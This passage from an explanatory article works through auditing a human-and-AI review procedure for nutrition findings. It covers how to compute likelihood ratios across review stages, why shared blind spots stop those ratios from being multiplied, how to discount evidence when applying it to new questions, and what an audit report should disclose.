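| The first officer accepts it | 72 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 3.0 (2.1–4.3) |
| It also survives the rebuttal | 63 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 5.3 (3.0–9.1) |
| The second officer also accepts it | 54 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 6.0 (3.1–11.5) |

These officers are harder to fool than some real judges. Across all of Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges ended up accepting the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of only 1.3.

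### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Across all 200 findings, the second officer accepted 70 true claims and 20 false ones, a ratio of 3.5. Multiplying this by the 5.25 from the first two stages gives 18.4, about three times the ratio the tester measured.

The multiplication would be right if the second officer's mistakes had nothing to do with the earlier ones. But of the 12 false claims that got past the first officer and the critic, the second officer accepted nine. That is 75%, compared with 20% of false claims overall. The officers have similar training and miss the same kinds of flaw. For tests *A* and *B*, the correct rule is

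ratio for passing both = P(*A* | true) / P(*A* | false) × P(*B* | *A*, true) / P(*B* | *A*, false)

The second fraction uses only claims that have already passed *A*. Here it is 86% divided by 75%, or 1.14, so the second officer adds very little.

In Litvak's results, all 11 systems missed the same 7 in 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, that figure would have been about 1 in 6,500. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, although combining different models did.

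### The discount and the decision

The tester now has to decide how much of the measured ratio of 6.0 applies to unsettled findings. After the nine months, 16 of the 40 findings have held up. Seven of those 16 had passed all three stages, as had four of the 24 that did not hold up. The ratio of these pass rates is 2.6, but with so few findings the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 7.5.

One way to apply a discount is to raise the ratio to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

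posterior odds = prior odds × (measured ratio)^*w*

The evidence carries over in full if *w* is 1 and not at all if *w* is 0. The estimate from the unsettled findings is about 0.54, but the interval runs all the way from 0 to 1. Two nutrition scientists also compare the questions and point out that most of the new proposals concern lifelong diets, while the settled findings mainly concern short trials of single nutrients. The tester sets *w* to 0.5 and shows what other values would imply.

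| *w* | Discounted ratio | Chance that an accepted finding holds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 72% |
| 0.75 | 3.8 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 51% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% |

The funder shouldn't pay for a trial on this evidence, because the probability exceeds 60% only if *w* is at least 0.7. If the tester had multiplied the ratios without applying the discount, the probability would have been 89% and the funder would have paid for the trial.

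The audit still helps the funder decide which findings to review next. The funder sends the accepted findings to nutrition scientists for a full review before committing any money, but doesn't discard the rest, because with the same discount a finding that fails the procedure still has a 23% chance of holding up. As more trial results come in, the tester can improve the estimate of *w*.

### What the audit report should state

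*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on two rates that each application has to supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. An honest audit report should give both, or say that the tester didn't measure them. It should also state:

- which version of the system the tester used, with what instructions, and who the judges were
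- where the known answers came from, and how those questions differ from the ones people will ask
- how many true and false claims the judges accepted at each stage, with the uncertainty, since a ratio alone hides how many truths they rejected
- every test the tester ran, including abandoned ones and any participants left out
- how the tester combined the tests, and whether the judges or critics were likely to share blind spots
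- the prior and the discount, the reasons for both, and how far the discount would have to change to reverse the decision
- which changes to the system, the judges or the questions would make the results out of date
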